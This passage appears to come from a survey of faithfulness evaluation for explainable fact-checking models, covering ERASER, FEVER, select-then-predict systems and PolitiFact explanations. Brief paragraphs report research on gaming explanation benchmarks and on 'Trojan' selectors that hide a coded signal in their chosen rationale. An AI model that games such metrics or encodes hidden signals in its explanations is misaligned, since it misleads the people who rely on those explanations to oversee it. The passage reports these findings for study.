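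Deleting the tokens with the largest attention weights lowered the model's confidence by 3.7 percentage points on average, about as much as deleting random tokens did (3.4). Attention also agreed with the human rationales no better than random scores did, which is unusual for ERASER. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, attention scored 0.525 for agreement against 0.074 for random scores, although its comprehensiveness score was only 0.010. DeYoung and colleagues conclude from the whole benchmark that attention may be plausible without being faithful, but on FEVER there is no sign that it is either.

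Gradients scored slightly better than chance on comprehensiveness but worse than chance on sufficiency. LIME scored far better than gradients on both. Deleting its top tokens lowered the model's confidence by 21 points, while keeping only those tokens lowered it by just 1.4 points. But LIME has an advantage because it selects words by deleting words and observing the output, much as the test does. Its lead shows that it predicts the effects of deletion well, but is weaker evidence that it would do best on a different kind of test.

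In the random baseline, deleting up to half the tokens barely reduced the model's confidence. The evidence may have appeared more than once, or the model may have relied partly on cues in the claim's wording, a known weakness of FEVER. Either would limit the score any set of highlights could reach.

### Unfamiliar inputs and repeated evidence

A model trained on complete articles may react unpredictably to one with words missing. Its confidence may fall because the input is unfamiliar, even if the deleted words did not affect its original verdict. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) notes that evaluations typically remove words or replace them with fixed values, and argues that altered inputs should resemble the model's training data.

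The random baseline partly addresses this objection. Random deletion leaves just as many gaps as LIME's deletions but caused a drop of only 3.4 points, so gaps alone can't explain LIME's 21-point drop. They may still explain some of the difference, since an article without its names and dates is probably stranger than one missing a random selection of words. Another response is to retrain the model on text with the same share of tokens deleted, so that gaps become familiar. DeYoung and colleagues mention ROAR, an existing method that does this, but chose to reuse the original model. A retrained model may rely on words that the original ignored, which is a problem when the aim is to explain the original's verdict.

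Unfamiliar inputs also make the scores easy to manipulate. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) dramatically improved a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions or explanations on normal test inputs. Their method works because complete articles, isolated rationales and articles with the rationale deleted all look different. A model can therefore behave normally on complete articles but get excellent scores by giving its verdict high confidence when it sees only the rationale and low confidence when the rationale is missing. Hsia and colleagues also defeated EVAL-X, a set of metrics meant to resist such exploits.

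This is mainly a problem for anyone who compares models from different developers or trains a model to score well. The FEVER table compares methods on one fixed model that nobody had tuned for the test, so this kind of manipulation can't explain LIME's lead.

Repeated evidence causes the opposite error, a low score for words that the model did use. Suppose Nolan's article gives his year of birth twice and the rationale contains only the first mention. Deleting that mention might lower the probability of "refuted" from 0.90 to 0.89, because the second mention is still in the input. The comprehensiveness score would be 0.01, as if the date had almost no effect on the prediction. Averaging over larger deletions helps only if the method also ranks the second mention highly.

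A tester can detect the problem from the sufficiency score, because the first mention is still enough for the verdict on its own. But a model that relies only on the claim's wording gets the same combination of scores, because any rationale, even "film director", will seem sufficient. To tell the two cases apart, the tester can run the model on the claim with no evidence. If the probability of "refuted" stays near 0.90, the date was not needed for the verdict.

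### Differences between models, lengths and annotators

A comprehensiveness score of 0.2 may be high for one model and low for another. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) found that the lowest and highest averaged scores a model can obtain on short reviews differ clearly between models. Adjusting for these limits substantially changed which models appeared most faithful but largely preserved the order of the highlighting methods. The ranking of LIME, gradients and attention on one FEVER model is therefore more reliable than any comparison between that model and another.

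Deleting more text usually damages the prediction more, so a method that highlights whole phrases can beat one that highlights single words just because it deletes more. Deleting a fixed percentage of the text prevents this within a dataset, but the same percentage is far more text in an encyclopedia article than in a tweet.

The comparison with human rationales has a different weakness, because what people mark depends on the instructions they are given. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, tested this on 100 film-review sentences and 100 commonsense questions. Three crowd workers annotated each text under each of seven sets of instructions. Some instructions asked for words that "support" the answer, some included examples, and one asked for words whose removal would reduce the worker's confidence. On the film reviews, workers marked between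 21 and 45 per cent of the text, depending on the instructions. The instructions about removal produced the shortest rationales and the best agreement between workers.

The instructions even changed which highlighting method scored higher. Chiang and Lee measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When examples encouraged workers to mark long phrases, plain gradients scored 0.41 and Integrated Gradients, a variant that adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, scored 0.34. When workers were given the question about removal, Integrated Gradients scored 0.47 and plain gradients 0.42.

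FEVER's rationales may be more stable because they consist of whole sentences, which leaves annotators fewer choices. When DeYoung's team re-annotated 24 FEVER documents, their kappa with the existing rationales was 0.85. But whole sentences are a poor standard for judging highlights of individual words. The rationale for Nolan's year of birth would include every word of the sentence that states it, so a method that ranked "1970" first and the rest of the sentence low would score lower even though its explanation was sensible. This mismatch may partly explain attention's poor agreement with the rationales on FEVER, although LIME was scored against the same rationales and did somewhat better.

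### Highlights that link the claim and the evidence

ERASER tests single tokens and continuous passages, but not highlights that link words in the claim to words in the evidence. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared highlights of single tokens with links between two tokens and links between two spans, which are short runs of neighbouring tokens. They generated each type using attention, Integrated Gradients, and Shapley values, which average a token's effect on the output over many combinations of the other tokens. They tested the highlights on FEVER and on SNLI, a textual-entailment dataset, with the language models BERT and BART. They compared the types of highlight for each combination of dataset, model and technique, making 12 comparisons in total.

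A pair of spans contains more text than a single token, so the researchers deleted or kept the same number of tokens for each type of explanation. They also recorded whether the verdict changed, whereas ERASER measures the fall in confidence. Single tokens had the best comprehensiveness results in 7 of the 12 comparisons, and token pairs in the other 5. Span pairs were never best on comprehensiveness, but they had the best sufficiency results in 7 comparisons. Sun and colleagues explain that spans include words that make an explanation coherent but contribute little to the verdict. Deleting these words therefore has little effect, but keeping them gives the model more meaningful text when everything else is removed. On FEVER, however, both token pairs and span pairs often failed to beat random selections on sufficiency.

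These results also complicate ERASER's finding that attention is no better than chance. With BERT, attention gave the most comprehensive single-token highlights of the three techniques, and single-token highlights always beat the random baseline on comprehensiveness. The experiment differs from ERASER's in several ways, including its measure of success. Sun and colleagues took attention weights from inside BERT's last layer, whereas DeYoung and colleagues took them from an attention step added after a second network. ERASER's result therefore applies to one way of extracting attention from one model, and another developer could not assume that it holds for their system.

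The researchers also compared the tokens in each explanation with those that people had marked when linking claims to evidence. These are the average precision figures for BERT on FEVER, in per cent:

| Type of highlight | Shapley values | Attention | Integrated Gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 58.1 | 56.9 | 61.1 | 63.1 |
| Token pairs | 66.9 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 65.9 |
| Span pairs | 67.0 | 68.7 | 72.2 | 67.5 |

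All three single-token methods did worse than chance with both BERT and BART. Sun and colleagues conclude that links agree better with human reasoning. But much of the advantage of span pairs on FEVER comes from how they select text, since random span pairs score 67.5. Only two of the three techniques beat that figure with BERT, and one beat the equivalent figure with BART. Finding the correct links was much harder than finding the correct tokens. The best score for matching whole span pairs on FEVER was 28 per cent, against 19 per cent for random pairs.

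Another test measured simulatability, which is how much highlights help someone predict the model's verdicts. In place of a person, a second model learned to predict the first model's verdicts, either from the plain input or from the input with the highlights marked. For BERT on FEVER, the second model's F1 score was 80.0 without highlights, 82.3 with attention highlights on single tokens and 85.3 with attention-based span pairs. Span pairs also helped most in the majority of the 12 comparisons.

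Better prediction does not guarantee faithfulness, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation example. Highlights could help the second model just because their pattern differs between supported and refuted claims.

The deletion test also cannot show whether a model used a link or only the tokens it connects. A link differs from two separate highlights because it represents a comparison between the tokens, but Sun and colleagues delete a link by deleting the tokens at both ends, just as they would for two separate highlights. Suppose the model becomes less confident in refuting Nolan's supposed year of birth after someone removes "1960" from the claim and "1970" from the evidence. This shows that the model depended on at least one of the dates, but not that it compared them.

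### Tests where the source of the answer is known

These tests have no correct answer to compare the highlights with, because nobody knows which words the model used. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, designed cases in which the source of an answer is known. They first ask a language model a question without supporting text, to find out what it has memorised. They then supply a passage that contradicts the memorised answer. In one example, the memorised answer is that Newport County football club has its headquarters in Newport, but the passage places them in Ankara. If the model now answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, so accurate highlights should fall in the passage, ideally on the word "Ankara".

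There are four scenarios: one contradictory passage, one irrelevant passage that names a wrong answer, two contradictory passages with different answers, and one irrelevant passage with one contradictory passage. The experiments covered four datasets and five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Passages averaged about 40 tokens in two datasets and several hundred in the other two.

Sun and colleagues tested attention, Integrated Gradients, and feature ablation, which masks one token at a time and measures the effect on the answer. They also introduced MechLight, which uses the weights of a single attention head as highlights. A language model contains many attention heads, components that each compute their own attention weights, and MechLight selects the one that most favours the chosen answer over its rival.

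The first test was whether the scores of the five highest-ranked tokens in the passage could be used to tell if an answer came from the passage or from memory. With one contradictory passage, feature ablation removed about 20 per cent of the uncertainty about the source, MechLight about 17 per cent, and attention and Integrated Gradients only about 9 per cent. With two passages, the task was to tell which one had supplied the answer. MechLight did best, but removed only about 25 per cent of the uncertainty.

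Finding the exact answer word in a single contradictory passage was easier. MechLight and Integrated Gradients typically ranked it about third, feature ablation about sixth and attention about seventh. Integrated Gradients could often locate "Ankara", but it was little help in telling whether an answer had come from the passage. A user who saw the word highlighted would have only weak evidence that the model had relied on the passage.

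Accuracy fell as passages grew longer. With two long passages, feature ablation and Integrated Gradients tended to favour the later one, while attention and MechLight favoured the earlier one. These positional biases remained after the researchers swapped the passages. A fact-checker that retrieves several long documents could therefore highlight the wrong one partly because of its position.

The researchers also computed deletion scores for two of the models. These scores use the logarithm of the answer's probability, so they are not comparable with ERASER's. The table shows the scores for World Capital, a dataset of short passages about capital cities, beside the results for identifying the source of an answer. Those results summarise all the models and datasets with one contradictory passage.

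| Method | Uncertainty about the source removed | Comprehensiveness, Qwen2.5-7B | Comprehensiveness, Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | about 20% | 122.7 | 113.6 |
| MechLight | about 17% | 119.3 | 104.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | about 9% | 118.0 | 114.5 |
| Attention | about 9% | 127.9 | 96.4 |

Attention had the best comprehensiveness score on Qwen and the worst on Pythia, both on FEVER and on Fakepedia, a dataset with much longer passages. Sun and colleagues call it surprising that methods with high faithfulness scores identify the source so badly, but elsewhere in the paper they suggest that faithfulness scores and accuracy go together. Feature ablation supports that link, since it came first or second on comprehensiveness in all four combinations of model and dataset. MechLight does not support it, since it was the most accurate method overall but came third or fourth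 each time.

The deletion scores may still be right despite this disagreement, because the two tests reward different things. Deleting only "headquarters" or a word in the question may be enough to change the answer from "Ankara", and a method that highlights those words may describe the model's behaviour correctly. The new test gives most credit for highlighting the passage and the answer word. MechLight may also have an advantage that it would lose in ordinary use. It needs both candidate answers in advance, and it chooses a different head depending on which answer the model gave, so the pattern of its weights may reveal the source partly through the choice of head.

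Applying the method to fact-checking verdicts would be difficult. Unlike the answer "Ankara", which appears in the passage, the word "refuted" seldom appears in the evidence, so there is no single word that the highlights should include. The design also depends on a conflict between the passage and the model's memory. If a model has already memorized that Nolan was born in 1970 and the evidence confirms it, the verdict could have come from either source. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that no gold standard exists for cases where the two agree.

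## Fact-checkers that decide only from the sentences they show

A highlight doesn't show whether the model used the marked words, because the model has also read the rest of the text. The select-then-predict design tries to solve this by limiting what the model can read. One module, the selector, picks words or sentences from the evidence. A second, the verdict module, receives only the claim and the selection, so a sentence that the reader doesn't see cannot have influenced it directly. DeYoung and colleagues consider such systems "inherently faithful" and therefore did not compute deletion scores for them, but they add in a footnote that this assumes the two modules are independent.

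### Training the selector

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, proposed a version that learns without human rationales. They tested it on beer reviews, where the task was to predict the reviewer's rating for appearance, smell or palate. Training adjusts both modules together to minimise

cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (words selected) + λ₂ × (switches)

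The developer sets λ₁ and λ₂. A switch is a point where the text changes from selected to unselected or back. Selecting three neighbouring words in the middle of a review involves two switches, while selecting three scattered words involves six, so the formula favours short phrases. For appearance, 96 per cent of the selected words came from sentences that people had labelled as being about appearance. For an attention model that selected about as much text, the figure was 81 per cent.

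Joint training is difficult because the selector either keeps or drops each word, so it can't be trained by the usual method of following small changes in the training loss. Lei and colleagues sampled several selections for each review and made those with lower training loss more likely. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review of the field, calls this difficulty a drawback of the original design and describes training the modules separately as a remedy.

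The BERT-to-BERT pipeline that DeYoung and colleagues built for ERASER works this way, with one BERT model as the selector and another as the verdict module. The selector learns from sentences that people marked as evidence, mixed with random unmarked ones, while the verdict module learns from only the marked ones. This is simpler, but the annotations cost money, and the verdict module is not trained on badly chosen sentences.

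Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, avoid both the annotations and the sampling. They pair the claim with each sentence of the article, add one input that contains only the claim, and run a single BERT model on each input separately. The model scores each input for "supported" and for "refuted", and the higher score is the model's confidence for that input. Softmax turns these confidences into weights. The table uses invented scores for the false claim "Christopher Nolan was born in 1960".

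| Input | "Supported" | "Refuted" | Weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and the sentence with his year of birth | 0 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| Claim and a sentence about a film | 1 | 0 | 0.04 | 1.31 |
| Claim alone | 0 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

The error is small when the model gives the correct verdict a high probability. Training minimises the weighted sum of the errors, here about 0.085. The film sentence contributes 0.055 of that despite its tiny weight, so training makes the model less confident about it. The weights must add up to 1, so the model cannot reduce the sum by becoming less confident about every input. After training, the input with the highest confidence supplies both the rationale and the verdict.

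### Results on FEVER

These are the results on ERASER's version of FEVER. Token overlap is an F1 score that compares the selected tokens with those in the human rationales. DeYoung and colleagues reimplemented the design of Lei and colleagues for the benchmark.

| System | Learns from human rationales | Verdict F1 | Token overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | no | 71.8 | 0.0 |
| Lei and colleagues | yes | 71.9 | 23.4 |
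| BERT-to-BERT pipeline | yes | 87.7 | 81.2 |
| Glockner and colleagues | no | 90.1 | 73.7 |
| Glockner and colleagues | yes | 90.7 | 85.1 |
| BERT on the whole article | no | 90.2 | none |

The first row suggests that building a fact-checker to decide only from the sentences it shows does not guarantee that those sentences explain its verdicts. The system's verdicts were far better than chance, yet the sentences it selected had no measurable overlap with the evidence people had marked. The wording of the claims could explain this. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation*, trained a model on claims with their articles, and it still reached 75.6 when tested on the claims alone. A model can therefore score 71.8 without seeing any evidence when it is tested.

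The system of Glockner and colleagues performs almost exactly as well as a BERT model that reads the whole article, so the restriction barely affects performance on FEVER. The dataset suits this approach, since a single sentence is enough for nearly 99 per cent of the training claims. About 90 per cent of the system's verdicts were correct, but it gave both a correct verdict and a complete human rationale for only 72 per cent of claims. For another 18 per cent, the verdict was correct but the sentence was not one that annotators had chosen. Some of those sentences may still be good evidence, because Glockner and colleagues note that FEVER's annotations are not exhaustive.

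### Training for faithfulness, consistency and confidence

Atanasova and colleagues took a less strict approach in 2021. Their model reads the claim and all the sentences together, gives each sentence an importance score, and uses the scores in reaching its verdict. Information from one sentence can reach the vector of another, so nothing in the design guarantees that the selected sentences determined the verdict. The researchers instead trained the model towards three properties, in addition to training it on human rationales:

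- For faithfulness, they ran the model on the selected sentences alone and again on the unselected ones. Training rewards the model when the first run preserves its original verdict and penalises it when the second does. A further penalty discourages selections that are much longer or shorter than a set share of the text.
- For data consistency, they masked ten random words in a FEVER input and penalised any change in the sentence scores.
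- For confidence indication, they used the highest, lowest and average sentence scores and their spread to predict the model's confidence in its verdict, and penalised the difference from its actual confidence.

On FEVER the gains in ordinary performance were small. The middle column compares the selected sentences with the human rationales.

| Training | Verdict F1 | Sentence F1 | Verdict and rationale both correct |
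|---|---|---|---|
| Human rationales only | 89.3 | 93.9 | 80.1% |
| With faithfulness | 89.5 | 93.3 | 75.4% |
| With data consistency | 89.7 | 94.4 | 80.8% |
| With confidence indication | 87.9 | 93.8 | 78.5% |
| With all three | 89.6 | 94.3 | 80.9% |

The properties themselves improved more. Data consistency training cut the average change in sentence scores from 3.68 to 2.56, and confidence indication training cut the average gap between the model's confidence in its verdict and its confidence in the top-scoring sentence from 0.10 to 0.05. Without faithfulness training, the model kept its verdict in 85.1 per cent of cases whether it had only the selected sentences or only the others, so the selection was no more decisive than the text it left out. With faithfulness training, the selected sentences preserved the verdict in 97.4 per cent of cases, but the unselected ones still did so in 83.6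 per cent.

One of the paper's examples is the claim that Zoey Deutch did not portray Rosemarie Hathaway in *Vampire Academy*. The original model refuted it with a probability of 0.99 and gave as its rationale a sentence about Deutch's date of birth and profession. After faithfulness training, the model gave the same verdict with the same probability but selected the sentence that names the role. This rationale is clearly better for a reader, but it is less certain that the verdict depends on it, since the model was just as confident before.

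Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the unselected sentences preserve so many verdicts because FEVER articles often repeat their evidence, and perhaps because the model learned spurious cues. Their test of the model on the claim alone supports the second explanation. Faithfulness training lowered the F1 score on this test only from 75.6 to 73.4. Data consistency training seems to have had a larger effect, lowering it to 68.2, but accuracy on the same test barely changed (75.7 to 75.6 per cent), so the model probably did not rely much less on the claims.

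This model still needed human rationales. Without them, its agreement with people's choice of sentences fell from 93.9 to 56.1, and all three properties together raised it only to 57.3. Glockner and colleagues' model, which processes each sentence separately, reached 79.7 without them. Processing the sentences together makes it harder to learn which one matters, because each sentence's vector also reflects the others.

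### What the construction does not guarantee

A strict select-then-predict system guarantees that the verdict module received only the displayed text and the claim. Glockner and colleagues limit this guarantee to whole sentences, since the verdict may depend on only one word of a sentence. It may also depend on the claim alone. They tested their system on 717 examples that other researchers had built so that phrases in the claims no longer indicate the verdict. Its F1 score was 65.1, about 25 points lower than on ordinary FEVER and practically the same as the 64.5 of a BERT model without a selector. The system rarely picked the claim-only input as its rationale, so a reader would nearly always see a sentence of evidence, even when the verdict depended mostly on the claim's wording.

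Another gap is that nothing explains why the selector chose one sentence over another. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes two resulting failures. In one, called a "Trojan", the selection carries a hidden signal. Suppose a selector predicts from the whole article whether a claim is true, then picks a sentence with brackets if the claim is false and one without if it is true. A verdict module trained alongside it can learn this code. The verdicts would be accurate and the rationale sufficient, but the verdicts would not depend on what the sentence says.

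In the other failure, the "dominant selector", the selector makes an implicit decision and steers the verdict module towards it. It does this by choosing one-sided evidence, without needing a code. From PolitiFact's article on Eric Johnson, a selector could give the verdict module either the sentence that puts the largest American well blowout in 1969 or the one about the two blowouts of 1970. The module would probably support the claim in the first case and refute it in the second. Each rationale would faithfully report the evidence the module received, but neither would show that the selector had already made the decision.

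The three systems differ in how easily their selectors could develop a private code, in which the choice of sentences itself signals the verdict. Lei and colleagues train their modules together, which makes such a code possible and rewards it. The modules of the BERT-to-BERT pipeline share no parameters and train separately, so a code is unlikely, although the selection can still be one-sided. In the system of Glockner and colleagues, no part of the network reads the whole article, which rules out a code based on it. But the system displays whichever sentence produces the most confident verdict, so choosing the sentence also chooses the verdict. Many rejected sentences had scores close to the maximum, and a reader cannot tell whether the displayed sentence narrowly beat one that supported a different verdict.

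This seldom matters on FEVER, where, according to Glockner and colleagues, an article contains evidence for or against a claim but not both. A film review can contain both, since a critic may praise the actors and still dislike the film. On these reviews, the system scored 53.3 without human rationales, while BERT scored 90.1 using the whole review. An article that concedes one point and disputes another, such as the one on Johnson's claim, resembles a film review more than a typical FEVER example.

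The design also does little for coverage. Glockner and colleagues deliberately measured whether a rationale was sufficient, not whether it was complete. For example, either of two sentences in Joan Crawford's article is enough to support the claim that she married four times. They also built a version that could select two sentences, but it did so in at most 1.3 per cent of cases on FEVER. A sentence may also lose its meaning on its own. "Her first three marriages ended in divorce" does not identify anyone, and a malicious writer could exploit such gaps, so the researchers recommend showing the selected sentence in its context.

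### Whether models notice missing evidence

A selector can also pick a sentence that doesn't give enough evidence to judge the claim. The right verdict is then "not enough information", but ERASER removed this label from FEVER, so the systems in the table above have to answer "supported" or "refuted" whatever sentence they receive. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022) examined whether models use the label when they have it.

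They started with sufficient evidence and removed either a whole sentence or an optional part of one, such as a date, an adjective or a subordinate clause, keeping the remaining text grammatical. They gave the shortened evidence to three models (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) that had all judged the claim correctly from the full evidence. The data came from FEVER, VitaminC and HoVer. VitaminC pairs claims with edited versions of Wikipedia sentences. HoVer's claims require evidence from several articles, and its labels merge "refuted" with "not enough information". Crowd workers then decided whether the remaining evidence was enough, with high agreement (a kappa of 0.81).

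| What the three models concluded | Cases | Evidence insufficient, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| All found it sufficient | 1,000 | 430 |
| They disagreed | 1,000 | 823 |
| All found it insufficient | 1,000 | 972 |

The models are therefore reliable when all three classify something as missing, but wrong 43 per cent of the time when all three classify nothing as missing. This is not the general error rate for omissions, because the researchers chose equal numbers of cases from each group. Missing sentences were harder to detect than missing phrases. Among the FEVER cases that all three models classified as sufficient, people disagreed with the models in 119 of 200 cases with a missing sentence and 51 of 200 with a missing phrase.

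The models detected 63 per cent of important omissions when the missing phrase was a date, but only 21 per cent when it was an adverb. If a claim says that someone "heavily revised" a screenplay, evidence that he revised it is not enough to verify the claim, but a model is likely to treat it as enough. Political claims often depend on such qualifiers, as Johnson's does on "major".

In another example, the claim was that Atlantic Records originally released Celine Dion's album *Unison*. The remaining evidence stated only that the album "was originally released on 2 April 1990", but BERT classified the claim as supported, probably because of the shared words. A select-then-predict system could show that sentence as its rationale, and the rationale would be entirely faithful to the verdict module.

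Training can reduce the problem. Atanasova and colleagues removed information from the training evidence and, where two other models agreed that the remaining evidence was insufficient, added the example labelled as insufficient. They also added sentences that resembled the claim but did not settle it. For RoBERTa on FEVER, this raised the F1 score on the omission test from 59.1 to 69.6 and on ordinary claims from 88.7 to 89.2. The model still refuted the claim "The Times is a website" with no evidence, presumably because of what it had learned earlier.

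### Language models as the verdict module

That last error is more serious when a large language model gives the verdict. The developer can restrict the model's input to two sentences but can't remove what it memorised in training, so the displayed sentences may not be the only evidence it uses.

A language model can at least decline to answer. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) tested how reliably one does this for scientific claims. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, evidence that was related to a claim but did not settle it. Without further training, the model recognised 96 per cent of 54 such cases that people had checked. It did so well partly because it overused the label for insufficient evidence, giving it to 45 per cent of all test claims when only 34 per cent deserved it.

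The researchers then trained the model on examples in which "not enough information" always came with a placeholder in place of evidence. It learned to recognise the placeholder perfectly, but its success rate on the 54 cases fell to about 1 per cent. When trained instead on a mixture of missing, irrelevant and incomplete evidence, it succeeded on 86 per cent of them and recognised refuted claims much better than the untrained model did. A smaller model failed in the same way on FEVER after placeholder training, scoring 1.0 on placeholders and 0 on related but insufficient passages. Good results on empty evidence therefore do not reliably predict how a verdict module will handle a plausible but inadequate sentence.

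Results on real-world claims are no better. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that in the second shared task on AVeriTeC, a collection of claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated, no system scored above 0.1 on the claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence. It also cites Joren and colleagues, who found that large models tend to answer when the context is insufficient, while small ones often abstain or make mistakes even when it is sufficient. In the paper's own system, a verdict of insufficient evidence can come from the component that judges the evidence or from a validation rule that overrides that component, and an explanation that showed only the evidence would not tell readers which.

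## PolitiFact reports: extracted sentences as explanations

Most FEVER claims need only one sentence of evidence, but a political claim such as Eric Johnson's usually needs several, and a reader has to learn how they weigh against each other. In 2020, Atanasova and colleagues published the first study of how to generate explanations for such claims. Their system summarizes a long PolitiFact report by copying out four sentences as the explanation. A second version also predicts PolitiFact's rating. Neither version limits what the model can read, so the four sentences may not be the ones that led to the verdict.

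### Reports and justifications in LIAR-PLUS

The system learns from LIAR-PLUS, a dataset of 12,836 statements that Alhindi and colleagues released in 2018. PolitiFact articles usually end with a short section that sums up the reasons and gives the rating. Alhindi's team separated this section from the article and stored it as the gold justification. They also deleted every sentence with words identical or similar to the rating, so that a classifier could not copy the answer.

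Atanasova and colleagues left out reports with fewer than three sentences. They trained on 10,146 of the remaining claims and kept 1,255 for the final test. The reports average 39 sentences (904 words) and the justifications average four (89 words), so the system has to discard about nine tenths of the text.

Some of the gold justifications are just the last five sentences of the article, which Alhindi's team used as a substitute when there was no closing summary. Russo, Tekiroğlu and Guerini (2023), in *Benchmarking the Generation of Fact Checking Explanations*, found these substitutes so poor that they dropped them from their own version of the dataset.

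### ROUGE and the four target sentences

A model that selects sentences needs examples of good selections, but the journalists wrote their justifications in new words and did not mark sentences in the report. Atanasova and colleagues therefore created the examples automatically by finding the four sentences in each report that best matched the wording of its gold justification. They chose four because the average justification is four sentences long.

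They measured the match with ROUGE, which stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced it as a set of measures that count the words and word sequences a computer's summary shares with a person's. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. For ROUGE-2, the calculation is

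recall = shared pairs / pairs in the human text

precision = shared pairs / pairs in the computer's text

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. Suppose the human text is "over half of the trials were cancelled" and the computer generates "over half of the trials were successful". The two share six of seven words and five of six word pairs, so ROUGE-1 is 86 and ROUGE-2 is 83, even though the computer's sentence is wrong. "Most temporary modifications ended early" is roughly right but scores 0 on both.

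The selection is greedy, adding the sentence that raises the score most at each step without revisiting earlier choices. Even these target sentences average only 22.2 on ROUGE-2. Over 70 per cent of the words in a justification also occur in the report, but far fewer of its word pairs do, because the journalists reworded what they had written. A low score therefore does not prove that the selection is bad. Atanasova and colleagues print three sets of target sentences with ROUGE-L scores of 60, 43 and 26, and judge that all three convey the main points of the justification.

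### The extraction model and the joint model

The extraction model uses DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to encode the claim and the report. DistilBERT accepts at most 512 tokens at a time and most reports are longer, so the model processes overlapping stretches of 300 tokens and averages the vectors where they overlap. It then estimates the probability that each sentence is one of the four targets. The four most probable sentences become the explanation.

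The joint model does the same and also chooses among PolitiFact's six ratings, from "pants on fire" to "true". It keeps one set of vectors for the explanation, h_E, and another for the verdict, h_F, and lets information pass between them:

new h_E = α₁h_E + α₂h_F

new h_F = α₃h_E + α₄h_F

Training sets the four α values along with the rest of the network. It minimises 0.9 times the error on the sentences plus 0.1 times the error on the rating, weights that bring the two errors to about the same size. Predicting the rating as well was meant to make the model prefer sentences that matter to the rating.

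By ROUGE, this did not happen:

| Explanation | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four sentences of the report | 28.11 | 6.96 | 24.38 |
| Extraction model | 35.70 | 13.51 | 31.58 |
| Joint model | 35.13 | 12.90 | 30.93 |
| Target sentences | 43.57 | 22.23 | 39.26 |

Both models scored much higher than the first four sentences of the report, and the extraction model was slightly ahead of the joint model on every measure. But the comparison favours the extraction model, because the researchers chose the target sentences by ROUGE-2 and that model is trained only to find them. The joint model is also trained on a second task, which may lead it to choose other sentences.

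Atanasova and colleagues scored the predicted verdicts by macro F1, which averages the F1 score over the six ratings. A model that read only the four target sentences scored 0.300, and one that read the whole report scored 0.313. They take this as a sign that the sentences most similar to the justification omit information that bears on the verdict. The gap is small, but the joint model's score of 0.323, the highest of the three, is consistent with that interpretation.

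A model that read the gold justification scored 0.443, although the justification is a tenth as long as the report. The journalist's summary evidently makes the rating easier to infer, perhaps because the journalist weighs the evidence there, or because some of the wording still suggests the rating after the filter has removed the obvious words.

### What the summaries of the Moore claim leave out

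In 2012 Dan Sebring, a Republican candidate for Congress in Wisconsin, ran a radio ad against his opponent, Gwen Moore. The ad called her the state's most absent member of Congress and said she had missed nearly 17 per cent of votes in the second quarter of that year. PolitiFact rated this Mostly True. Moore had missed 50 of 299 votes that quarter, but it was her worst quarter, and her chief of staff explained that her sister had needed brain surgery and then had a stroke. Over the whole session, which began in January 2011, Moore missed 6.98 per cent of votes. That was still the highest in the state's delegation, with Paul Ryan next at 3.09 per cent.

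The table compares the three explanations that Atanasova and colleagues print for this claim.

| Point in PolitiFact's article | Gold justification | Extraction model | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The figure of nearly 17% is correct | yes | no | no |
| Moore's rate over the whole session was lower | yes | no | yes |
| She was still the most absent over the session | yes | no | no |
| Sebring picked her worst quarter | yes | no | no |
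| A family crisis coincided with the absences | no | no | no |

The extraction model's summary repeats the ad, gives two averages for other members, and ends with the question of whether Moore really is the most absent member. It doesn't include the answer, and its only figure for Moore is the one in the ad.

One of its sentences is also misleading. "That, again, compares to the median of 2.5 percent" comes straight after the ad's 17 per cent, so a reader will compare those two numbers. In the original article, the sentence follows a list of members' records over their whole time in Congress, where Moore's figure is 5 per cent. The model copied the sentence accurately but still produced a comparison that PolitiFact never made, so extraction can be unfaithful to the evidence even though it prevents invented sentences.

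The joint model's summary is better. It gives the 6.98 per cent figure and adds that Moore missed only 3.4 per cent outside the first two quarters of 2012, and that she had the delegation's worst record in the quarter Sebring cited. A reader can work out that the ad used an unusual period, but can't tell that Moore also had the worst record over the longer period, which is a large part of why the claim is mostly true.

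A model limited to copying sentences could still have included the omitted information. One sentence in PolitiFact's article says that Sebring cherry-picked the quarter, and the next says that Moore ranked first for the session anyway.

The gold justification is also incomplete because it leaves out the family crisis. A summary that included the crisis would cover the article better but would probably get a lower ROUGE score, because the extra words would not match any in the gold justification.

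### A gold justification without the reason

The Rubio example exposes a more serious problem with the reference. In a Senate debate in October 2010, Marco Rubio said that over half of 1.3 million temporary mortgage modifications, made under a federal programme to prevent foreclosures, had defaulted. Sherman (2010), in *Rubio claims that among more than 1.3 million temporary mortgage modifications*, found that 51 per cent of trial modifications (699,924 of 1,369,414) had been cancelled. But a Treasury spokesman told her that the most common reason for cancellation was missing paperwork, followed by default. She rated the claim Half True because Rubio's number was right but he gave the wrong cause.

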